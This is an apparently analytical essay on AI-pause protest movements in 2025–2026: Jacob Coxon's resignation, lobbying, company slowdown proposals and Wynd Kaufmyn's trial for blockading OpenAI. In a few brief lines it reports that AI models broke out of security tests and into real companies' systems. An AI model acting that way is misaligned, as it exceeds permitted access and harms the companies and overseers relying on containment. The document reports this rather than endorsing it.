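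PauseAI UK estimates that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, attendance would have grown from 300 at the February march to about 700 by 21 November, so even the lower reports of the November march are consistent with the trend. But a few small protests are weak evidence of a steady growth rate. One of PauseAI UK's two hopeful scenarios ends with a million people marching on Westminster. Starting from 1,000, that would take ten more doublings, or nearly six years, which is longer than many of its supporters think they have. The group hopes that a serious but survivable AI disaster would speed up the growth. Its other scenario needs no mass march, only 10,000 volunteers who lobby their MPs relentlessly.

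Lack of money also limits the campaigns. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, and its parent organisation could guarantee funding only until the end of June 2026. A network of American political committees that favours rapid AI development started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to Transformer.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from very large amounts of text. He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks.

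*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researcher distinguished between OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but felt "locked in a race to get there first". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. CTech reports his view that preventing a race might eventually require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

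The post had 115 million views by the next day and more than 150 million a day later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and Fortune (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had said much the same before; PauseAI had been saying it for three years.

This time, people working at AI companies agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do reliably what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, says in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that employees in more senior positions are generally more worried. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI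 companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI research. That summer, AI models had broken out of security tests and into the systems of real companies.

Meyer's idea of political openings explains this better than framing does, because the message was an old one.

Sceptics suspected that the warnings were a marketing stunt, since saying a product might destroy the world implies that it is powerful. That is hard to believe of Coxon, who left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though his leaving doesn't show that his forecast was right. Axios urged Congress to take the warnings seriously, but even it called them vague and impossible to validate.

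PauseAI UK gained most from the publicity. "Suddenly the message clicks," Miller told Foot, who reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up within days. If that means at least 20,000, the roughly 1,000 people who marched in November amounted to at most 5% of that number. This is another example of the free-rider problem, since marching takes far more time than signing up.

The news also became less accurate as it spread. Foot's article refers to warnings of a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade, which combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date. Hubinger had given his figure for the next ten years, and Coxon had given no probability. When asked about the 10%, Miller called it "somewhat optimistic" unless AI development pauses.

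### What each group wants

| Group | Main demand | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A treaty to pause training of the most powerful systems until people know how to build them safely | Governments |
| Stop the AI Race | A public promise to pause if every other major developer credibly does the same | Chief executives |
| Stop AI | A permanent ban on superhuman AI | Governments and companies |
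| Irreplaceable | A freeze while the public and Congress set rules | Congress |
| Pull the Plug | Legally binding citizens' assemblies on how AI should develop | The British government |

PauseAI addresses its demand to all the world's governments. Under its proposal, an international agency would decide when developers could safely build more powerful systems, and any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the use of a superhuman one. PauseAI thinks governments could enforce this because so few companies can make the most advanced computer chips. Like the 1946 plan for uranium, the proposal would require rival powers, now the United States and China, to agree on who takes the first risk. PauseAI argues that China's government does not want to lose control of AI either, and that bitter rivals made agreements during the Cold War.

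Stop the AI Race asks for much less. Under its conditional pause, no company has to stop unless all the others do, so a chief executive who makes the promise gives up nothing at first. Any company that would rather see everyone pause than everyone race has a reason to agree, though one that would prefer to race on alone has a reason to refuse, or to promise and then cheat. The condition also becomes harder to meet as the number of companies grows. If each of eight major developers had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance of all eight agreeing would be only 43% (0.9⁸).

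Two companies have come close to making the promise. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause. Sloan quotes the Anthropic Institute, a research body within Anthropic, as saying it expected the company would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. Sloan admired the demand because a company could meet it. But Anthropic's version depends on a way to check that nobody is training a model in secret. None exists yet, and one would still have to be developed even if every chief executive made the pledge. Michaël Trazzi of Stop the AI Race, who had earlier gone on hunger strike outside DeepMind, was more hopeful. He told Campbell that once everyone had agreed to a pause, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI."

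Stop AI, whose members have blockaded OpenAI's offices, wants a ban that would stay in place whatever safety researchers later discovered. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national trade unions founded Irreplaceable in August 2026 to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and to press for federal laws. Its proposed freeze is the least defined of the five demands. Forsberg's nuclear freeze listed what each side would stop making, but a freeze on AI still has to distinguish improving a model from maintaining one.

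Unlike the other campaigns, Pull the Plug wants to change who makes decisions about AI. In *Let People Control AI*, it invited people to an assembly after the December march to discuss the results of a citizens' assembly on AI. As with Extinction Rebellion's assembly, the members might not choose what the campaigners hope for, and could prefer cheaper electricity and better medicine to a pause.

### Joining extinction to jobs, art and data centres

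People came to the February march for very different reasons. Outside Meta's office, the crowd shouted that they did not trust technology companies with their jobs, data or children. A children's book illustrator had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". One speaker, who had won a lawsuit against Apple over its app store, barely mentioned AI. Transformer found that the environment, especially data centres and their water use, was among the most prominent concerns.

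Others had come because they were afraid of dying. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who has interrupted her degree to volunteer for PauseAI. She thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years and cries about it several times a week.

Bringing these people together has advantages. Worried illustrators far outnumber people worried about superintelligence, and harm that has already happened is easier to explain than a forecast. The two halves of the movement had often treated each other as a distraction. Lurken argued that they did not have to choose between current and future harms. PauseAI and Pull the Plug brought similar numbers to the march. PauseAI UK regards unemployment and autonomous weapons as a stepping stone, because people who worry about them may come to worry about extinction too.

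The difficulty is that different fears have different remedies. A town may stop objecting to a data centre if the developer builds it elsewhere or pays for the water, and an artist may be satisfied with a licence fee, but neither concession would slow the development of superintelligence much. The nuclear test ban campaign lost many of its supporters to a similar concession, the treaty of 1963. Still, if a country built far fewer data centres for any reason, it would train fewer large models.

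Some people who take extinction seriously would rather not ally with those who oppose AI for other reasons. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who works on AI safety, told Transformer that they would be overwhelmed by passionate people who understand the problem badly, citing arguments over data centres' water use. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US wants to accept anyone who supports the group's proposals, whatever their reasons, but also to avoid the party divisions that formed over climate change in America. That will be difficult, because many conservatives who fear superintelligence would not join a march for some of the other causes. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright, damage to the environment and harm to women, minorities and trans people, but not extinction. The December march, which had climate, anti-racist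 and trade union sections, does not seem to have been larger than PauseAI's own march two weeks before.

Polls suggest that most of the public is sympathetic. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI, 60% of people in Britain supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. In a 2025 American poll for the Future of Life Institute, 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it was proven safe. Campaigners commissioned the last two polls. All three came before Coxon's resignation, so current opinion may differ. Support in polls also doesn't always turn into votes, as the nuclear freeze campaign found in the 1984 election.

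There is little research on which AI protest messages work. According to Transformer, Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat. That finding is useful for designing placards, but it does not show whether they would change anyone's mind about a pause. The experiments on climate protest would be easy to repeat for AI.

### Lobbying and legislation

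PauseAI's American branch, which is independent of the wider group, brought volunteers to Washington in April 2026 for a four-day conference called PauseCon. They practised lobbying, met congressional staff and demonstrated outside the Capitol. Organisers arranged meetings for at least 60 people. Volunteers asked for a treaty with China to halt the most advanced AI, a public statement from each member of Congress about the risk of extinction, and support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal.

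One participant found it hard to tell how well the meetings had gone, because politeness is part of a congressional aide's job. Everyone this participant met worked for a Democrat, but Republicans controlled the committees. In one office, the congresswoman only had time to say hello between votes. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher who spoke at the conference, recalled an aide asking him whether he was one of the idiots who wanted China to win. He answered that it would obviously be foolish for the United States to pause alone and that it should negotiate with China, which apparently made the aide think.

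PauseAI held a conference in the European Parliament in Brussels in February. The speakers included Stuart Russell and Brando Benifei, one of the EU AI Act's main authors. Benifei thought the code of practice under the Act could extend to models that companies use only internally. This matters to PauseAI because an AI system could be dangerous before its developer sells it. Some participants later met their own representatives, but the law has not changed as a result so far.

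British campaigners can cite more signs of influence. In August 2025 PauseAI UK published a letter in which more than 60 politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not let the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, examine its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months later it gave the institute early access to the next model, Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK also proposed the parliamentary debate on AI safety held that December, sent every MP a briefing and drafted some of the speeches.

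The letter and the debate were effects of the campaign, since both began with PauseAI UK. The campaign may also have influenced DeepMind, but this is unproven. The request was easy to grant and the change came soon after the pressure, conditions under which protest has usually done best. But a report in *Time* had embarrassed the company at the same time, and the government institute presumably wanted access too.

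Lobbying without marches may also achieve this kind of result. By May 2026, ControlAI had persuaded 125 British legislators to support its campaign on superintelligence, 93 at Westminster and the rest in the devolved parliaments. It held more than 160 meetings to do this, and arranged most of them by writing to people it did not know.

Other developments pleased the campaigners but apparently were not their work. On 15 September, the day PauseAI UK protested outside Downing Street, the minister Louise Haigh told the Trades Union Congress that the government must "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of AI development. She evidently meant Coxon and his colleagues, not the protesters. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for an AI law and an independent regulator, according to Anadolu Agency, but its concern was human rights. Britain still had no law specifically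 on AI in October 2026, according to a House of Commons briefing reported by CiudadCCS.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which contains the largest demand to reach a legislature. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine *Reason* objected that these traits would make some existing AI illegal. Supporters could reply that a ban has to take effect before superintelligence exists, but the objection shows how hard it is to define something that nobody has built.

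Congress has not passed the bill. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and the protesters outside Anthropic that month wanted the same thing. The campaigns may have helped to make such a bill respectable, but its sponsors introduced it in the month Coxon resigned, after a summer of AI break-ins, so there are plenty of other possible explanations. Sponsors can also introduce a bill to make a point, as Kennedy and Hatfield did with the nuclear freeze.

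### Scientists for and against

Scientists have signed the campaigns' statements more often than they have joined protests. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support for it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field. The 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause, but this ban had no fixed end date. A few researchers have also joined protests. One from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, attended their first protest at the Capitol during PauseCon.

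The campaigners tend to overstate how far experts agree with them. PauseAI's announcement of the February march quoted Russell as saying that most experts put the chance of extinction at between 10 and 50% if companies build a superintelligence. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the median answer was 5% for extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question specified a loss of control over advanced AI. These figures aren't directly comparable with Russell's, which assume a superintelligence is built, because not everyone surveyed expected one. In 2023, PauseAI's supporters had also quoted averages of between 14 and 40%, but a few high answers can raise an average far above the median. Even 5% would be an extraordinary risk to take with everyone's lives, so the campaigners don't need the higher numbers.

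The campaigns' predictions about timing are weaker than their estimates of probability. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport remembers a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away. Three years later, it had not happened. Bertrand Russell made the same mistake in 1961. A movement that tells recruits they have two years will have to explain itself if the prediction fails. But AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, so these failed predictions are poor evidence that the danger is distant.

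Other critics accept the danger but object to the protests. People who work on AI safety have mostly tried to influence companies and governments from inside. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, fears that a popular movement would spread crude proposals and make careful organisations look bad by association with "perceived crackpot protesters". The British research on climate protest gives some reason to doubt that such organisations would suffer, since even roadblocks did little measurable harm to moderate groups. But those studies measured the views of the general public, and a safety institute depends on a few officials and executives who may be less forgiving. Another obstacle, according to Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, is that people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

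The quarrel over working for AI companies is sharper. PauseAI US refuses to cooperate with them and gives only cautious support to technical safety research, because some of it depends on the companies' goodwill and some may make AI more powerful. Its critics think this is a serious error. They argue that if the most worried researchers leave, the companies will carry on with people who worry less, and that only an international agreement could stop them. PauseAI's defenders answer that AI is advancing so much faster than alignment research that doing more of it would not close the gap in time.

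Much therefore depends on how soon superintelligence arrives and how much one more safety researcher can do before then. Both sides can agree that a single resignation barely slows a company with thousands of staff. Coxon had a large effect because he resigned publicly, in a post that got 150 million views. Few people could repeat that, since the hundredth such post will not get as many.

### The companies' own proposals

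By late 2026 company leaders were themselves proposing to slow down. In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing towards self-improving AI was risky, and favoured voluntary restraint and binding rules. OpenAI and Anthropic had also paused some training while they investigated their models' break-ins. Nolan attributes these pauses partly to the growing concern that led to the employees' letter. It makes sense that companies would listen to staff before marchers, because staff can refuse to work or resign. But the pauses were limited. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than any it had released.

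On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to cooperate, but warned that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The exchange is a more serious discussion of limits than any the 2023 letter produced, but the proposal falls well short of a pause because the limits would rise over time. There is no sign that either company was responding to the marchers.

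Companies that agree to slow down also face a legal problem. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the American government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said such work need not wait for one. The suit complicates Stop the AI Race's campaign, because a public promise to pause if everyone else does closely resembles what the subscribers object to. PauseAI's treaty is much harder to achieve but would largely avoid the problem, since companies that obey the same law have not conspired.

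## The blockade of OpenAI and the trial that followed, 2024–2026

In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, went to jail in San Francisco for helping to block the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters. News reports described her as the first person jailed for protesting against AI development. She belonged to Stop AI, which breaks the law on purpose, unlike PauseAI and most other campaigns. Her lawyer wanted to argue that the danger of human extinction excused what she had done.

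Sam Kirchner, a former engineering technician and neuroscience student, moved from Seattle to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024 to found Stop AI. According to KQED, most of its members had once shared a house in West Oakland. Guido Reichstadter left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign. Kaufmyn had taught at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026) reports that she had earlier protested against nuclear weapons and American policy in Central America.

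### Chains, a hunger strike and a subpoena

Members of Stop AI repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices between October 2024 and February 2025. The protest that led to Kaufmyn's conviction took place on Saturday 22 February 2025, when the offices were closed. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the group would lock the doors. Reichstadter said the protesters had a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives. He put a steel chain through the door handles and locked it, then sat down in front of the doors with Kaufmyn and others.

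OpenAI called the police. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS* (2026), officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, so the officers gave them citations and cut the chain. Levy, in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, describes three Stop AI members chaining themselves to the doors in 2024 to keep employees out, though this may have been an earlier blockade. KQED's reporter, who photographed the February blockade, describes only a chain on the doors.

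That September Reichstadter tried a legal form of protest, a hunger strike. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) describes how he set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's headquarters on 1 September and stopped eating, taking only electrolytes and vitamins. Two other men began hunger strikes against AI companies the same month. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge the existential risk from AI and call for an end to its development. Amodei did not respond, and Reichstadter ended his strike after 30 days because, he said, his "body was beginning to shut down".

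A hunger strike can pressure a company only if the company's leaders feel responsible for the striker or fear that the public will blame them. Otherwise it works as publicity. Reichstadter's strike got some publicity but no meeting, and there is no sign that it affected Anthropic's plans.

By November 2025 Reichstadter, Kirchner and Kaufmyn were awaiting trial. They admitted blocking the doors and said they were going to court to make more people aware of the danger of AI. That month a member of their defence team served Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. The defendants wanted Altman to testify about the risks of AI because he had described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Altman's lawyers objected. According to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading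 OpenAI HQ*, the court quashed the subpoena in December.

Reichstadter had gone back to OpenAI's offices on 4 December, although a judge had ordered him to stay away, and police arrested him again. The trial was due to start the next day, but the court put it off until the new year.

### The break with Sam Kirchner

By then Kirchner, one of the three defendants, was missing. He did not appear at a hearing on 21 November 2025, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. OpenAI locked down its offices the same day because of threats the authorities believed he had made. The next day Stop AI said publicly that he had assaulted a fellow member. The group said the attack and his statements had made it "fear that he might procure a weapon" and use it against employees of companies trying to build superintelligence. It also said it still cared about him. Kirchner announced that he was no longer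 associated with Stop AI.

No court had tested these allegations when Kaufmyn's trial opened in 2026, because nobody in the group had seen Kirchner since then. At a press conference that morning, she turned to the camera and asked him to get in touch.

Stop AI's warning came at a bad time for the group, which was about to ask a jury to see its members as peaceful people forced to act. Issuing it was still right, because if the fear was justified, the people at risk needed to know. A group that believes everyone's life is in danger also has a particular duty to take threats from its own members seriously.

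The episode also showed that some activists' arguments could be used to justify violence. At the same press conference David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs a safety nonprofit called Evitable, said that the companies "have put a gun to all of our heads". He was urging nonviolent action, but the law lets someone with a gun to their head use force. Reichstadter's talk at the February blockade of a right to protect his own life had the same implication. Like Bertrand Russell in 1961, Stop AI therefore needed a separate reason to reject violence. Its interim leader, Matthew Hall, described it to Levy first of all as a "nonviolent activist group", but did not give such a reason.

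There may have been violence against an AI company since then. On 14 April 2026, KQED photographed a man in a San Francisco court and titled the picture "OpenAI Fire Arrest". An arrest doesn't establish who started a fire or why, and the picture doesn't connect the man with Stop AI or any other campaign. The clearest public evidence of how campaigners respond to violence is therefore Kirchner's case, in which Stop AI warned people before any attack on a company had taken place.

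### Kaufmyn's trial

Kaufmyn was the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco. She faced four misdemeanour charges:

| Charge | California Penal Code |
|---|---|
| Interfering with a business | 602.1(a) |
| Trespassing with intent to interfere with a business | 602(k) |
| Unlawful assembly | 407 |
| Refusing to disperse at a riot | 409 |

The maximum sentence was a year in jail, though she guessed she would get about 30 days. About 20 supporters, most of them dressed in red, came to the press conference on the first morning. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came in response to the group's emailed announcement.

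The defence called Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* does not report what he told the jurors, but notes that he has long warned about the effects of uncontrolled AI development. His appearance alone was a small success for Stop AI, because British judges had kept comparable evidence from juries at the Wethersfield trial and in some climate cases.

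The San Francisco District Attorney announced on 9 June 2026 that the jury had convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts. Kaufmyn said that the verdict had surprised her after Russell's testimony and "made me disappointed in humans". Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said that Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the count of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues". The First Amendment protects free speech and assembly, and the law on that offence exempts people engaged in constitutionally protected activities, which may be why he dismissed the count. Several later reports still listed it among her convictions.

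Begert sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven because each day served counted as two. He also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order. Kaufmyn began her sentence on 14 August, according to IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ* (2026).

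### The necessity defence

On the day the trial opened, Kaufmyn said that Mishaan would use the necessity defence. The court had not yet decided whether to allow it.

It is unclear whether the jury considered the necessity defence. A Californian judge instructs jurors on necessity only if there is substantial evidence for every part of it, and neither the prosecutor's announcement nor Gazetteer SF's report of the sentence mentions such an instruction. Russell's testimony suggests that the judge let the defence present some evidence of the danger, but a judge can hear evidence and still decide that it isn't enough. ynet reports that the jurors were not persuaded that Kaufmyn's fear justified breaking the law. This could mean that they considered necessity and rejected it, or simply that they found her guilty.

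California's standard jury instruction sets out what a defendant must prove. The standard of proof is that each point is more likely true than not, which is much lower than the prosecution's. Kaufmyn would have had to show that:

1. she acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else;
2. she had no adequate legal alternative;
3. her acts did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided;
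4. she actually believed that her acts were necessary to prevent the harm;
5. a reasonable person would also have believed this in the circumstances;
6. she had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

Federal courts in the western United States are stricter. In *United States v. Schoon*, decided in 1991, a federal appeals court ruled that people who commit indirect civil disobedience, which breaks a law other than the one they object to, can never use the necessity defence. The defendants had entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, splashed fake blood and obstructed its work to protest against American spending in El Salvador.

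The judges said that the mere existence of a lawful government policy is not a harm that a court can weigh against a crime. They also found that obstructing a tax office was unlikely to stop the spending, because Congress would still have had to reverse its decision. Since Congress could do that, they reasoned, campaigning was always a lawful alternative, however poor its prospects.

*Schoon* does not bind a Californian judge applying state law, and it concerned a government's policy rather than a company's project. But its reasoning fits much of Kaufmyn's case. Her disobedience was indirect because she had no objection to the law of trespass. Her protest was in one respect more direct than the one in Tucson, because she was obstructing the company that she thought was causing the danger, while the clerks at the tax office had nothing to do with El Salvador. If the chain had stopped dangerous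 work, the point about Congress would have been weaker.

### Applying it to the blockade

The first difficulty is showing that there was an emergency. In November 2025 Kaufmyn said that she and the other defendants believed there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". Courts normally apply the defence to more immediate dangers, such as a fire, where the harm will come in minutes or hours. The defendants could reply that the test should be when the last chance to prevent the harm comes, not when the harm arrives. A passenger who sees the pilot set a course into a mountain an hour away need not wait until the last minute to act. Reichstadter made a version of this argument when he wrote that nobody knew which day would be the last on which people could stop the race to superintelligence.

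But that argument could not show that the last chance came on 22 February 2025, because it would have applied equally well to any Saturday that year. An emergency that can continue for years leaves time to try other things, which makes the next requirement harder to meet.

Kaufmyn had lawful alternatives in the narrowest sense, since the police had offered to let her protest on the pavement. She could also lobby, march, write or go to court. Her best reply was that an alternative has to be adequate, and that open letters signed by tens of thousands of people had not made any major company pause. This is a serious point, but courts are reluctant to accept it because almost any group that has failed to change a policy could say the same. It was also too early in 2025 to conclude that lawful campaigning had failed, because the largest AI protests, the resignation of Jacob Coxon and the bill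 to ban superintelligence were still to come.

The weakest part of the defence is the claim that the blockade was necessary to prevent the harm. The chain was on the doors of a closed office, and the police removed it the same day. OpenAI's computers were in data centres elsewhere, and its staff could work from home. Even if the blockade had kept everyone out for a full working day and delayed superintelligence by a day, the danger would still have arrived a day later. The plan to ground aircraft at Wethersfield had the same weakness.

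So the blockade could help only indirectly, by persuading other people to act, which *Schoon* rules out as a basis for necessity. The defendants came close to admitting this. Reichstadter said that the blockades had "gotten attention around the world", and all three defendants had said that they went to trial for the publicity. They were probably right about what they could achieve, but saying so made necessity harder to argue.

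They had a stronger case for the sincerity of their beliefs. Kaufmyn was willing to go to jail, and Reichstadter had starved himself for a month. It was also reasonable to believe in the danger. Members of Stop AI often cited Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 20%, and the heads of the leading companies had themselves signed a statement about extinction. Neither gave a date, so Kaufmyn's timescale of one to three years went further. But the jury instruction concerns whether a reasonable person would have thought the act was necessary, and someone who accepted Stuart Russell's warnings could still think it unnecessary to lock an empty office.

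This is why Altman's testimony would probably not have saved the defence. He could have confirmed that the danger was real, though Russell was better placed to explain it, but he could not have shown that the chain would reduce it. The two remaining requirements were easier to meet. A locked door can be dangerous in a fire, but that danger is small compared with extinction, and Kaufmyn had done nothing to create the risk from AI.

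A judge could therefore reasonably have refused the instruction, and a jury that received it could reasonably have convicted. Neither decision would show that the danger was imaginary. The necessity defence is meant for people who can prevent a specific harm by breaking a specific law, and a protester against an existential risk can rarely do that alone.

### What the prosecutor and supporters said

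District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said that the verdict sent a "resounding message rejecting the notion that protesters can endanger public safety". Her office's account makes this sound exaggerated, because it describes a chained door and a refusal to move, but no injuries. Better evidence for her side is that the police offered to let the protest continue on the pavement, which shows that they objected only to its location.

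Supporters called Kaufmyn the "Rosa Parks of AI". The comparison is inexact because Parks, unlike Kaufmyn, disobeyed the rules she was protesting against. The judges in *Schoon* drew the same distinction, citing sit-ins at segregated lunch counters as an example of direct disobedience.

*Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026) offers a fuller defence. Holdo, a political scientist at Lund University in Sweden, argues that citizens may have a responsibility to disrupt as well as a right to protest, because disruption forces people to face things they would prefer to ignore. He quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who found it absurd that Kaufmyn was going to jail while the chief executives who say their products may cause extinction were not. Tegmark's complaint has some merit as a criticism of the law, which punishes people for blocking a doorway but does not forbid anyone to build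 superintelligence. It doesn't show that the jury misapplied the law. Holdo describes her offence as refusing to leave when the police broke up the blockade, and doesn't mention the chain or the offer of the pavement.

Khan (2026) condemned the imprisonment in *AI Safety Protester Jailed*, written for the Human Rights Research Center, and urged the authorities not to punish activists disproportionately. Seven days is a real punishment for a 69-year-old who hurt nobody, but it is a small fraction of the year she could have received and of the four years that Roger Hallam of Just Stop Oil received on appeal.

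The jail sentence gave Stop AI far more publicity than the blockade or the start of the trial had. News outlets in Britain and Israel covered it, and Kaufmyn spoke from jail in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. Bertrand Russell had hoped his own sentence in 1961 would have the same effect. But Kaufmyn went to jail in a summer when AI models were breaking into real companies' systems, so editors already had reasons to be interested. Coxon's lawful resignation the next month attracted much more attention.

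She also complained in the interview that AI was fuelling surveillance and the war in Gaza, taking people's jobs, and causing suicides and mass shootings. These complaints may have helped her reach listeners who do not worry about extinction. They also made it harder to tell what would have satisfied her, since a pause in training larger models would leave most of these uses of AI in place.

### The turn to City Hall

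Kaufmyn and her fellow organisers had begun demonstrating outside San Francisco's City Hall before the judge ordered her to keep away from OpenAI. She said that the city's legislators were "the ones that need to stop those companies". She hoped to approach Rafael Mandelman first, the president of the Board of Supervisors, whom she knew from City College.

In 1976, opponents of gene-splicing in Cambridge succeeded by asking local politicians to act. But Harvard needed its laboratory to be in Cambridge, while OpenAI can train its models almost anywhere. San Francisco could embarrass the company or make it move, which might influence other governments, but it could not stop the research by itself.

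Other campaigners had started with legislators. On the same programme as Kaufmyn's interview, Connor Leahy of ControlAI called on governments to make it a crime to create superintelligence, just as it is illegal for a private company to build a nuclear bomb. His aim is very close to Stop AI's permanent ban, but he pursues it by briefing politicians, and he has testified to Congress. He said that most of the people he spoke to there had not heard of the problem and were often very concerned once they had. If he is right, lawful persuasion could still achieve a good deal, which weakens the case for breaking the law.

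Lawful protests have attracted more people than Stop AI has. Futurism reported that nearly 200 joined Stop the AI Race's demonstration outside Anthropic in March 2026, about ten times the number at either of Stop AI's press conferences during the trial. The comparison is rough because marches and press conferences are different kinds of event. Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban may also put off people who would support a pause, whatever they think of blockades.

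### The Washington occupation and a second hunger strike

Four days before Kaufmyn went to jail, more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* that they stayed for two hours and police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. The Sunrise Movement, a climate group, organised the protest with QuitGPT, an anti-AI campaign, as one of many that month in more than 20 states.

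The students unfurled a banner that read "Stop Stealing Our Future", and one of the organisers, Raya Gupta, spoke about jobs, clean drinking water and the technology industry's money in elections. Their protest was not about extinction, and it suggests that willingness to risk arrest over AI depends less on how dangerous people think it is than on whether they belong to a group used to this kind of action. The Sunrise Movement had years of experience with sit-ins. Many people who fear superintelligence work in research or technology. They are not used to protesting this way and have little confidence that it would help.

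*From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) finds a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates and their openness to drastic measures. As the weakness of Kaufmyn's necessity defence shows, someone can be convinced of the danger and still doubt that a blockade would reduce it, so the gap need not mean that advocates are insincere. *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)* (Raemon, 2026) accused Anthropic of "extremely reckless AI development", but the protest it announced was a rally asking the government to ban recursive self-improvement, or the companies to stop it voluntarily.

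Four days after that rally, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside the same building. According to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026), he wanted Anthropic to stop work on recursive self-improvement, stop training and developing AI altogether, and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. These demands went well beyond Reichstadter's, which had started with a request for a meeting. Several people fasted with Callender on Thanksgiving, and he was still on strike on 2 December, his tenth day.
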